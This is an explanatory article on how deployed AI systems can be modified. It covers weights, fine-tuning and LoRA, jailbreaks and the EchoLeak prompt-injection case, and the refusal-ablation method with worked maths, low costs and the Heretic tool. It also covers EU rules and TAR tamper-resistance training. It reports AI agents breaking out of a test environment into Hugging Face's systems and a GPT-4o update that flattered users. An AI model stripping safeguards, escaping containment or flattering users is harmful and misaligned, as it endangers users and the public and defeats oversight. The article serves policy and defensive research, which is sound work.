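# How hard it is to modify deployed AI systems

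## What can be changed in an AI system, and by whom

A chatbot consists of a large language model, a program that produces text one fragment at a time, and the ordinary software and computers that run it. Developers release these models in two main ways. Some publish the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model, which is called an open-weight model. Other developers keep the weights of their models on their own servers and let the public send questions over a network. These are called closed models. The choice of release method strongly affects how hard a system is to modify, but it isn't the only factor, because the model is only one of several parts that someone could change.

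*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes a model, which is the trained artefact, from a system, which is what results when somebody builds that model into an application with an interface, data connections and safety filters. One model can be part of many systems with quite different risks. OpenAI called the document accompanying its release of two open-weight models a "model card" instead of a "system card" because other people would build the systems (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

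### The parts of a deployed chatbot

A model's weights are stored in one file or a handful of files. One of Meta's Llama 3 models has 8 billion weights, which take up 16 GB at 2 bytes each and fit on a cheap memory stick. Developers can make the files smaller by storing each weight less precisely. OpenAI stores most of the weights of gpt-oss-120b at 4.25 bits each, so the model's 116.8 billion weights take up about 65 GB and it runs on a single data-centre chip. Changing the weights alters the model itself, which affects every conversation with that copy until someone loads different weights.

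Activations are the numbers that a model computes while answering a question and discards afterwards. Someone who runs the model can change its answer by adding to some activations or zeroing out others, without changing the file that stores the model's weights. The effect normally ends when the intervention does, but refusal ablation, which removes the internal direction that represents refusal, can be made permanent by editing the weights.

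The system prompt is plain text containing the operator's standing instructions, which the software places before whatever the user types. The operator can rewrite it in minutes, and the change applies to every conversation that starts afterwards. In gpt-oss, a short phrase in the system prompt also sets how much the model reasons before answering. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank conflicting instructions, with the system prompt first, then the application's developer, then the user, and tool output last. Training doesn't guarantee that the model will follow this ranking, and a person who runs gpt-oss at home writes the system prompt themselves.

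Many chatbots also keep notes on earlier conversations. The software usually saves these in a database rather than in the model's weights, and adds the relevant ones to later prompts. A false note therefore keeps affecting the answers to one user, or to everyone who shares the database, until somebody deletes it.

The software that does this is part of the harness, which gives a model its tools, memory and permissions. A language model on its own only produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into actions such as searching the web, running a program or deleting a file. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that scaffolding, a common name for much of the harness, can change performance significantly without any change to the model. Changes to the harness last until the next software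 update, and they can matter more than a change of model. A foolish instruction can do far more harm in a program with permission to erase a disk than in a chat window.

Input and output filters are separate programs, often small models, that check a question before it reaches the model and an answer before it reaches the user. Tightening a filter can block a subject for all users at once. Loosening it makes the subject available again, because the filter removes no knowledge from the model. Filters protect only where the operator controls the machine. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who runs an open-weight model can trivially switch them off.

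The last component is the hardware. Replacing a chip has little effect on a model's answers, but whoever controls the machine can usually read and alter everything on it. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that shields code and data even from the machine's owner, typically by keeping them encrypted in memory and decrypting them only inside the chip. This protection fails if the chip's own defences are broken. Some of these environments can also issue an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies exactly which software it is running. In principle, a developer could use such hardware to distribute a model that runs only on approved machines. Casper and colleagues call this hardware locking and doubt that it will suit more than niche uses, because it requires specialised equipment that many smaller developers could not afford.

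A system's attack surface is all the points where someone could read or change it. For an open-weight model on a home computer, that includes every part described above.

### How people change weights

The usual way to change a model's weights is fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. Each example pairs a prompt with the answer the trainer wants. For each batch of examples, the computer measures how likely the model is to give those answers, calculates which way to adjust each weight to make them more likely, and makes the adjustments. After enough batches, the model responds to new prompts in the manner of the examples. Hardly anyone edits weights by hand, and fine-tuning doesn't require the trainer to find out which weights do what.

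Developers use the same kind of procedure to make models refuse. The first and largest stage of training produces a model that continues any text, including harmful text. Refusal training then teaches it to decline harmful requests. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss with a method called deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety policies before it answers. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) adds that OpenAI also filtered harmful content from the earlier training text, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, and halved several biology datasets. Filtering limits what a model learns, while refusal training limits how it uses what it has learned. Further training can reverse the effect of refusal training. According to studies reviewed in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a few harmful examples can be enough, and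 even fine-tuning on harmless material sometimes weakens refusals by accident.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a lot of memory. The standard procedure stores roughly three numbers per weight during training, so the 8-billion-weight model needs 24 billion numbers, or 48 GB at 2 bytes each. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which avoids most of this memory use by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on to them.

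Most weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the 8-billion-weight model 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so a square grid of that width holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. Call the grid W₀. LoRA leaves it alone and adds the product of two thin grids, B (4,096 by 16) and A (16 by 4,096), so that the model computes with

W = W₀ + BA

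The product BA is as large as W₀ and can change every entry in it, but only the numbers in B and A need training. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the count of these numbers as the rank times the sum of W₀'s inputs and outputs. With a rank of 16, that is 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, or about 0.8% of the 16.8 million in W₀.

The saving makes an add-on less flexible than a full update. At rank 16, an add-on can change the grid's output in only 16 independent directions, compared with 4,096 for a full update. Hu and colleagues suspected that adapting a finished model needs few directions, and in their tests on GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, a rank of one or two could be enough. When they used rank-4 add-ons on only some of the grids, the file for each customised version shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB. Memory use during training fell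 less, from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, because the machine still has to hold the frozen model. Anyone who has the weights can merge the add-on into them and later subtract it. The merged model runs as fast as the original.

### Five levels of access

A person's position decides which of these changes are open to them.

| Position | Can read | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Asks questions over a network | Answers, sometimes the model's written reasoning | Their own prompts and stored notes |
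| Fine-tunes through a provider | The same, plus the results of their own training | A private version on the provider's servers |
| Owns a device that contains the model | Whatever the device's locks leave exposed | The copy on that device, if the locks give way |
| Downloads the weights | Every weight and activation | Everything about their own copy |
| Works inside the company | Weights, training data and internal tests, as far as their clearance goes | Potentially the version that every customer uses |

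A business that builds a product on someone else's closed model belongs in the top row for the weights, but it writes its own system prompt and harness.

Charnock and colleagues divide this ladder into black-box access (sending questions and seeing answers), grey-box access (a limited view of the internals, or fine-tuning on one's own data) and white-box access (full view and control). Hurel and colleagues adopt the same scheme. Both groups were writing about access for invited safety testers, and Hurel and colleagues leave out open models, so a phone with a model inside it has no obvious place in their scheme. It belongs on the ladder between provider fine-tuning and downloading, because the owner physically holds the file but may be unable to open it if the maker has encrypted it and a protected chip does the decrypting.

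Fine-tuning through a provider gives a customer much less control than having the weights. The customer uploads examples, and the provider runs the training and keeps the altered model on its own servers. The provider can therefore screen the examples, add safety material during training, or repair the model afterwards. Hossain and colleagues note that a publisher of open weights can do none of this and has to build in any protection before release. A provider can also withdraw the service. *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's developer forum, quotes an email in which OpenAI says it is winding down fine-tuning and will let existing active customers start new training jobs only until January 6, 2027. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page confirms that customers' existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models.

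An employee who can alter the served model ranks above someone who has downloaded the weights because the employee's changes affect all the model's users, while the downloader's affect only one copy. The employee may see no more of the weights than the downloader does. If someone stole a closed model's weights, they would have everything a downloader has.

### Tampering and jailbreaks

In the research literature, a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, though news reports often use the word for any trick that gets forbidden output from a chatbot. A jailbreak leaves the model unchanged, while tampering changes its weights or activations. Prompt injection resembles a jailbreak, except that the attacker hides the instructions in material that the model will process for someone else. Hurel and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw that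 researchers at Aim Security Labs found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in early 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot leak private data without any change to the model's weights. The effect of a jailbreak ends with the session, unless the software saves some of it to memory, whereas tampering affects everyone who uses the altered copy.

Tampering with a model can bring back abilities that prompts cannot. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight published methods to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology in a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. They then tried to recover it with five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks. The original model scored 0.70 on a multiple-choice test of the subject. One suppression method, ELM, lowered the score to 0.24, about what guessing would give. The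 best prompt attack raised it to 0.38, and the best tampering attack raised it to 0.71. The gap between the two kinds of attack varied with the suppression method. It was small in one case, but that model had trouble writing fluent sentences. Safety testing that relies only on prompts can therefore badly underestimate what an open-weight model will do after someone tampers with it.

### Reading a model without understanding it

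A person who downloads a model can inspect every weight and still not know what the model will do. The file is a very long list of numbers, with no written instructions such as "refuse this" or "recommend that", and any one behaviour depends on many of those numbers together.

Nobody can settle the matter by trying every possible prompt, either. OpenAI's tokenizer for gpt-oss, which cuts text into fragments, has 201,088 fragments to choose from. That allows 201,088^20 different prompts just 20 fragments long, roughly a 1 followed by 106 zeros. Che and colleagues note that this is vastly more than the number of particles in the known universe, and rightly conclude that the worst behaviour a tester finds is only a lower bound on the worst behaviour there is. The number of possible prompts also makes it hard to find a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger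 is present.

Access to a model's internals helps in understanding it. Charnock and colleagues describe tools that identify patterns in the activations associated with notions such as honesty or lying, and tampering with a model can reveal suppressed abilities. But these methods give only a partial view, and nobody can yet work out everything a large model will do by examining its weights. Changing a model is much easier than understanding it, because fine-tuning finds the necessary weight changes automatically.

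### Yardsticks for comparing cases

A downloaded file can be compared with a car or a guarded server on five measures: the skill, money and time a change takes, the ability lost, and whether the developer can reverse the change.

The skill needed to change an AI system ranges from typing a sentence to adapting published training code to defeating a protected chip. Undoing a safeguard takes far less time and money than training a model. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips to train gpt-oss-120b. Casper and colleagues suggest that even where a model withstands thousands of steps of fine-tuning, running those steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They offer this as a rough possibility and leave open whether collecting suitable examples would be the real obstacle. Published figures are hard to compare because some researchers count training steps and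 others count text, computing power or effort.

The ability a model loses through tampering needs more attention than it usually gets, because a model that agrees to everything but can no longer reason is not much use. Tamper resistance therefore means how much effort it takes to undo a safeguard *without ruining the model*. In their headline comparison, Hossain and colleagues count only attacks that lower a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by at most 10% of its original value. Without this limit, some altered models looked dangerous because they were willing to answer, although they had lost much of the competence that would make their answers useful. Even with the limit, each of the 21 open-weight models they tested was vulnerable to at least one attack.

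They defend the use of a single exam by showing that when MMLU-Pro scores fall by a tenth or more, scores for mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions fall by as much in 79–89% of cases. This does not show that a model with a steady exam score has kept its other skills, so "little ability lost" in these studies means little lost on the test the researchers ran.

Whether a developer can reverse a release depends on who holds copies of the model. After OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same with its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI acknowledged at their release that it could neither add protections afterwards nor revoke access if attackers fine-tuned the models. By the time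 Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month from the model-hosting site Hugging Face, and taking the page down would not remove copies already made.

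## Downloadable models whose refusals are removed

A person who downloads an open-weight chat model can usually stop it from refusing requests without further training. The technique, called refusal ablation, came from research into what happens inside a model when it refuses. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, examined 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion weights. In each, they found a single direction in the activations that largely controlled whether the model refused.

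### How researchers found the direction

At every layer, a language model represents each fragment of text as a list of numbers, called activations. In the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, the list has 4,096 entries and can be pictured as an arrow in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of the entries. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions, in that the further the activations extend along one, the more strongly the concept affects what the model writes.

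Arditi and colleagues gave each model a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, and recorded the activations just before it began to answer. They averaged the activations for each set and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. This mostly cancelled out whatever the two sets had in common, such as being requests in English. If a model had only two numbers per fragment, and the averages were (5, 4) for harmful instructions and (2, 4) for harmless ones, the difference would be (3, 0), which points in the direction (1, 0). The team calculated many candidate directions from different places in each model and kept the one that performed best on a separate group of prompts.

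A difference between averages could be a side effect of refusal, so the researchers tested whether the direction helps to cause it. Erasing the direction from the activations made the models answer harmful requests that they had previously declined. Adding it made them decline harmless ones, including a question about the health benefits of yoga. Together, these results are good evidence that the direction helps to cause refusal. Because a model can give a useless answer without refusing, the researchers checked the answers for stock refusal phrases and also had a separate model judge whether the content was harmful.

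### Why removing it is a small edit

Call the activations x and the direction r, scaled so that its length is one. Erasing the direction means replacing x with

x′ = x − (r · x) r

The term r · x is the sum of the products of the matching entries of r and x, and it measures how far x extends along r. If x = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), then r · x = 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3, and subtracting 3 × (1, 0) from (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). Mathematicians call this a projection.

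In a real model, the direction doesn't line up with any single entry. If r = (0.6, 0.8), removing that direction from the vector (5, 0) gives (3.2, −2.4), so both entries change even though only one direction is gone. The 8-billion-weight Llama 3 would still have 4,095 other independent directions for representing everything else.

Erasing the direction from the activations takes special software that intervenes in every conversation. Arditi and colleagues showed that an edit to the weights has the same effect permanently. Each layer of a model adds its output to a running total, which later layers read, and grids of weights produce those outputs. If none of the grids can write anything along r, the running total never contains any of it. The edit to each grid W is

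W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

where rᵀW is r, laid out as a row, multiplied by the grid. To continue the small example, a grid with the rows (3, 1) and (4, 2) turns the input (1, 0) into (3, 4). With r = (1, 0), the edit sets the top row to zero, and the same input now produces (0, 4).

The part subtracted from W is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, the same form as a rank-one LoRA add-on. If W is a square grid 4,096 wide, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, but the whole change can be described with 8,192, none of which need training. The edited model is the same size as the original and runs in the same software at the same speed. Arditi and colleagues estimated that altering a 70-billion-weight model this way costs less than $5 in computing.

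After the edit, the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 complied with about 80% of a standard set of harmful requests when it had no system prompt, but with only about 23% when it had Meta's default one, which includes an instruction to be safe. This limit matters little to someone who runs the model at home and can delete the system prompt, but it would matter more to a customer of a service that kept the prompt in place.

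### One direction or several

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety training across languages, reviews two of the follow-up studies that complicate the earlier findings. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that one direction represents whether a request is harmful and another represents whether to refuse it. A model can therefore still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal.

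*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability or the request is too vague. Each kind has its own direction, and the safety-related directions lie closer to one another than to the rest. Yet pushing a model along any of them produces much the same trade-off, in which the model refuses fewer harmless requests but also fewer harmful ones. The paper attributes this to a core shared by all the kinds, along with features specific to each kind that shape how the model words its refusal. Removing a direction also leaves some components of refusal in place.

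So "a single direction" is too simple as a theory of how refusal works, but it is more accurate about how hard refusal is to remove. An attacker doesn't need to delete every component, only to weaken the shared core until the model answers.

### What the edit costs in ability

Arditi and colleagues gave several models the same tests before and after the edit. The altered Llama 3 with 70 billion weights scored 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 79.9% for the original. Its score on school mathematics problems fell from 91.2% to 90.8%. The clearest loss was on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, where its score fell from 61.8% to 59.5%. TruthfulQA scores dropped for all the models they examined. The team attributes this to the test's many questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse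 to discuss.

Fine-tuning can also remove refusals, but it seems to do more damage than ablation. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, compared the two methods on Meta's Llama 3 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. They asked the models 100 harmless trivia questions and had another AI model grade the answers. The fine-tuned Llama models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals, while models altered by ablation scored about the same. Multiple-choice scores barely moved under either method, so multiple-choice tests alone would not have revealed the damage from fine-tuning.

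None of these exams measures how an altered model treats the person using it. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, told NPR that some altered models respond to violent plans with cheerful encouragement (*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, carried by WXXI News). His observation comes from demonstrations rather than measurement, but a model that cannot refuse is plausibly also worse at telling a user that a plan is bad. That would affect harmless users too, such as someone who wants a frank opinion of a foolish investment.

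### Larger models have more to give away

Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI built their toolkit to measure what they call the safety gap, the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. Measuring this ability directly would require dangerous questions with expert answers, which would be dangerous to publish. They instead estimated it by multiplying the share of dangerous requests that a model answers by its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about related but harmless knowledge.

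The unaltered Llama models typically answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, and the altered ones up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy on the biology questions, but accuracy rose with size, from around 55% for the model with 1 billion weights to about 85% for the one with 405 billion. If both models answered 95% of requests, multiplying that share by accuracy would give the small model a score of 0.52 and the large one 0.81. With safeguards in place and 5% of requests answered, the large model would score 0.04. A developer who tested only the unaltered models would therefore see almost no increase in danger with size.

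The calculation also shows that the growth comes from larger models containing more knowledge. Refusal training suppresses the answers of large and small models about equally well, so removing it makes more knowledge available from the larger ones. The same is presumably true of any model whose developer did not filter the knowledge out of the training data.

The figures are a much less certain guide to practical danger. Passing a multiple-choice biology test is very different from carrying out an attack, and the multiplication is valid only if models are as competent on dangerous questions as on the harmless substitutes. The researchers acknowledge that their measure will be too high if this is not the case. They studied only two families of models, neither of which had safeguards designed to withstand tampering. The result for the 405-billion-weight model comes from fine-tuning alone, because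 they couldn't perform ablation on the compressed version that fitted on their eight chips.

Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, was an exception in its family because it answered far more of the dangerous requests than the other models did, even before anyone altered it. The *Financial Times* chose this model for the best-known public demonstration of the technique.

### From research code to a web page

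In 2024, refusal ablation required someone who could read a research paper and adapt its code. In May 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that it had used Heretic, a free program that automates the procedure, to remove the safeguards from Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware (republished in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*). The altered model responded to questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison.

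Noam Schwartz told NPR that anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 can now do this. He heads Alice, an AI security company that tested altered models with the newspaper. His claim is reasonable for small models. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB at 2 bytes per weight, far more than a cheap laptop's memory. Altering one at home requires a compressed version, a better computer or a rented one.

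Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the *Financial Times* that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release the year before, and had downloaded those models 13 million times. He also said that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These claims come from a developer promoting his own software. Download counts also exaggerate the number of users, since one person may download several versions of a model and an automated system may download the same file repeatedly.

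NPR found that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024. According to NCITE's research, they now outnumber models on the site whose safeguards people removed by other methods. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the AI news site Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) gives a figure of more than 6,500 for July 2026, but it covers models with any of the labels "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". The two 2026 totals differ too much in scope to show how fast the number grew between them. Many entries are also likely to be versions of the same few originals, compressed to different sizes.

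The difficulty of the edit no longer matters to most people who want an altered model, because somebody else has done it and posted the result. They can also pay to use a copy on somebody else's servers, so they don't need a suitable computer. According to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, a company called Abliteration.ai sells access to altered models through a web browser. One is a version of GLM-5.3, a large model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. The company that sells the access says its service lets computer security teams reproduce attackers' behaviour. It offers a moderation layer that customers can configure, and it had not set up robust identity checks when it launched.

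A hosted service, unlike a downloaded model, has an operator who can see users' questions, block a customer or receive a court order. A user with something to hide would therefore be better off with a private copy.

Hugging Face's conduct as a platform operator has become controversial. Stokel-Walker reported on 11 November 2026 that the site had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many other altered models remained, and questioned whether it was following its own content policy. Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late*, citing the publication Hive Security, says the site also removed an altered GLM-5.3 that had broken the policy. In Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source*, the company's head of public policy, Irene Solaiman, says Hugging Face has to be permissive towards its contributors. She was discussing intrusions by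 hackers, and worried that repeated attacks would push open platforms to restrict access.

Even a strict policy would be hard to apply, because a police trainer simulating a terrorist plot and a would-be terrorist may use the same model file. GitHub, which distributes Heretic, told the *Financial Times* that it bans material that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows code that could be misused, because such code has educational and security value. Weidmann told NPR that he is working to keep his tool available if platforms start removing altered models.

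### How far open models trail closed ones

How much this matters depends on how capable the downloadable models are. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an October 2026 article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that closed models held the top eight places on a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and that open models trailed by only a few months. Older estimates of the lag are somewhat longer. The International AI Safety Report, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put it at less than a year, and the *Financial Times* wrote that open models have historically narrowed the gap within six to 12 months.

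The lag is the time an open model takes to match a level of performance that a closed model has already reached. It is an average over many tests, and the gap can be wider in a particular field. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, on a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems.

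If the lag is a few months, refusal training on the best closed model delays public access to an unrestricted equivalent by about that long. The delay can still be valuable because, according to NPR, companies can use the strongest closed models to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers have equally good tools. But this works only if defenders have access to the closed models and install the fixes in time.

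### Why a developer cannot recall a release

Publishers of open weights cannot undo a release the way OpenAI withdrew its faulty update to GPT-4o. A downloaded model can run without an internet connection, so its publisher cannot update it or see what people ask it. Anthropic, by contrast, screens questions to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts.

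Changing the licence doesn't help much either, because people willing to break it can ignore it. Pressuring one website also does little, since anyone with a copy can post it on another. Some users now stockpile models as a precaution. After Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, bloggers urged people to save the models they valued in case the site closed, even those too large for their current computers, Qazinform reported. Hugging Face's chief executive replied that the site would stay open.

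Because an open release is permanent, its developer also has to anticipate attacks that nobody has published yet. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, almost a year before Arditi and colleagues described refusal ablation, and the method works on it. The owner of a closed model could have responded to the paper by retraining the model or adding a filter, but Meta could build better protection only into later models. The threat from an old model does weaken as defences and competing models improve, but this doesn't help during the months when a new open model is close to the best available.

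### The case for publishing weights

Little of this research would exist without open weights. Arditi and colleagues had to read and edit activations in 13 models, which ordinary customers of a closed service cannot do. Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign in public disclosures that leading open-weight developers had tested their models with the safeguards removed. Outsiders could run those tests themselves because they had the weights.

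Privacy and cost are more ordinary reasons to use downloadable models. A hospital can run one on its own machines and keep patients' records on site. A small company can adapt one to its work, usually for less than a closed service would charge, without worrying that a supplier will withdraw it. None of these uses requires a model without refusals, but a publisher can't allow them and also prevent people from removing refusals unless the safeguards resist tampering.

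Some defensive work requires a model that will handle dangerous material. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed models, the models' safeguards blocked the work. Its co-founder Thomas Wolf said in ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* that the company tried several models before turning to an open one, which it could adapt for security research and run on its own machines. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* also describes the episode and mentions a July letter in which more than 70 companies defended open weights.

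Refusals did get in a defender's way during this emergency, but a defender in that position may not need a model that everyone can download. Closed developers could in principle give vetted security teams versions with fewer restrictions, though it is unclear whether they would do so quickly enough, or as readily for a small firm as for a famous one. Hugging Face is also not a neutral source, because hosting open models is its business.

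The broadest argument for open models concerns power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, told *MIT Technology Review* that the clearest case for them is to prevent a mass concentration of power and treat the technology as a public good. Weidmann objects to a few companies deciding what a machine may discuss, and fears a world in which only the powerful have unrestricted models. Open release may not prevent this, because it also benefits governments and criminal groups that have more computers than the average citizen. But without open models, everyone would depend on the judgement of a handful of firms, and outsiders could check little of what those firms claimed.

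Some experts compare open models with open-source software, whose flaws outsiders can find and repair. The comparison is only partly convincing, because nobody can read a model's weights line by line as programmers read source code, and a repaired model doesn't replace the copies already in circulation.

*Media Monitor* describes the dispute over open models as a contest between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to develop more of them, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who is more cautious. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that GLM-5.3 poses a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone can download and modify it. Both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute, since Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open models and Anthropic sells a closed alternative. Huang may still be right about the benefits of open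 models, and Amodei about the danger.

### What EU rules ask of someone who alters a model

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model (roughly, the organisation that develops it and puts it on the market). These include keeping technical documentation, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. Someone who modifies another developer's model can also become a provider. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

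If a modifier doesn't know how much computing the original model took and can't estimate it, the guidelines set a fixed figure to use instead. For models that the Act treats as posing systemic risk, the figure is a third of 10^25 operations, the amount of training computation above which the Act presumes that risk. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 operations.

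Refusal ablation takes far less compute than even the lower threshold. At $2 an hour, the full $5 that Arditi and colleagues estimated for a 70-billion-weight model would rent an Nvidia H100 chip for 2.5 hours, or 9,000 seconds. The chip performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the usual precision, so the total is no more than 9 × 10^18 operations. The threshold is over 3,000 times higher. Fine-tuning on 51 examples, as in the Safety Gap Toolkit, would also fall far below it.

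A person who strips the refusals from a model and posts the result therefore doesn't take on a provider's duties under this test. Computing power is a sensible proxy for how much a modification adds to a model's abilities, since new abilities usually take a lot of training, but it is a poor measure of safeguard removal. A few dollars of computing can turn a model that answers 5% of dangerous requests into one that answers 95%. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently, but the guidelines set out how the Commission intends to enforce it.

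A company that builds an altered model into a high-risk product, such as software for screening job applicants, must still meet the Act's requirements for that product, however little computing the alteration took. Criminal law covers much of the harm a person might do with the model's answers. The original developer of a model with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk, even if it publishes the weights. The Act puts most of the responsibility for an altered model on the company that released the original, which has to act before publication because it cannot do so afterwards.

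## Downloadable models trained to resist tampering

A publisher of open weights must build in any protection before release, and a few steps of fine-tuning undo ordinary refusal training. (A step is one adjustment of the weights, made after one batch of examples.) Several research groups have therefore tried to produce weights that are hard to fine-tune towards harm. They usually rate a defence by how many steps it withstands.

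The best-known method is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues designed it in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) to resist an attacker who has the weights and can run perhaps 500 steps of fine-tuning. They excluded attackers who could pay for a significant fraction of the model's original training, because they could train an unprotected model of their own.

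### How TAR works

TAR adds a stage of training in which the developer repeatedly attacks the model and adjusts it so that the attacks fail. To suppress knowledge of hazardous biology in the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, the team proceeded as follows:

1. They applied an ordinary safeguard, which scrambles the model's activations when it reads text on the subject.
2. They fine-tuned the model on such text for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
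3. At points along the way, they measured how well the attack was going, using similar text that the attack had not trained on.
4. They calculated which change to the weights would have made the attack less successful, and which would preserve the model's performance on harmless text.
5. They applied both changes to the weights as they stood before the attack, discarded the attacked version and started again from step 2.

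They ran this loop 750 times. In mathematical terms, TAR looks for the weights θ that make the following sum as small as possible:

λ₁ · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

Each L is a loss, a number that training reduces. In the first term, attack(θ) is the model's weights after a simulated attack, and L_TR is low if the safeguard survived the attack. E is the average over the attacks that the developer simulates. L_retain measures damage to ordinary ability by combining the model's errors in predicting harmless text with how far its activations on that text have moved from their values before step 2. The multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between protection and ability, and the team used 4 and 1 for biology.

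TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift, because calculating exactly how each starting weight affects the outcome of 64 later steps would take a great deal of computation. Suppose a weight starts at 2.0 and the attack moves it to 2.5. If the safeguard would work better with that weight at 2.4, TAR lowers the starting weight by the same 0.1, to 1.9. This is an approximation, because an attack that starts from 1.9 may not follow the same path.

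The choice of L_TR mattered. When the team tried to maximize the attacker's errors, the attack went badly for the first few steps and then recovered. Maximizing entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its predictions over the possible next fragments of text, worked better. Llama 3 has 128,256 fragments, so its entropy peaks at ln(128,256) ≈ 11.76, when it gives them all the same probability. A model in that state can't write a sentence about biology. In one test against TAR, the attacker's loss stayed above 7 for all 1,000 steps, meaning the model typically gave the correct next fragment a probability below e⁻⁷, or about one in 1,100.

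The team also built a version that protects refusals. Its L_TR is low if the model still assigns a higher probability to a refusal than to a harmful answer after the attack.

### What TAR's developers reported

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the biology version of TAR with multiple-choice questions on which guessing would score 25%. The original Llama 3 scored 70.5% and the protected model 28.1%. They then ran 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long or similar in design, and the protected model's average score rose only to 35.2%. With the best of the earlier methods they tried, the score rose back to 61.3%. The chemistry and computer security versions of TAR also stayed close to 25% on average.

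This protection reduced the model's general knowledge. On questions about other subjects, the biology version scored 54.7%, compared with 67.3% for the original. Lowering λ₁ from 4 to 1 raised the general score to 62.5%, but it also raised the biology score after an attack to 39.9%.

The refusal version did much worse. After fine-tuning attacks, it complied with 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama 3. Before any tampering, it complied with 31.4%, about twice the ordinary model's 14.7%. Its conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3. A developer would give up conversational quality and some resistance to jailbreaks for a model that still complies with most harmful requests after tampering.

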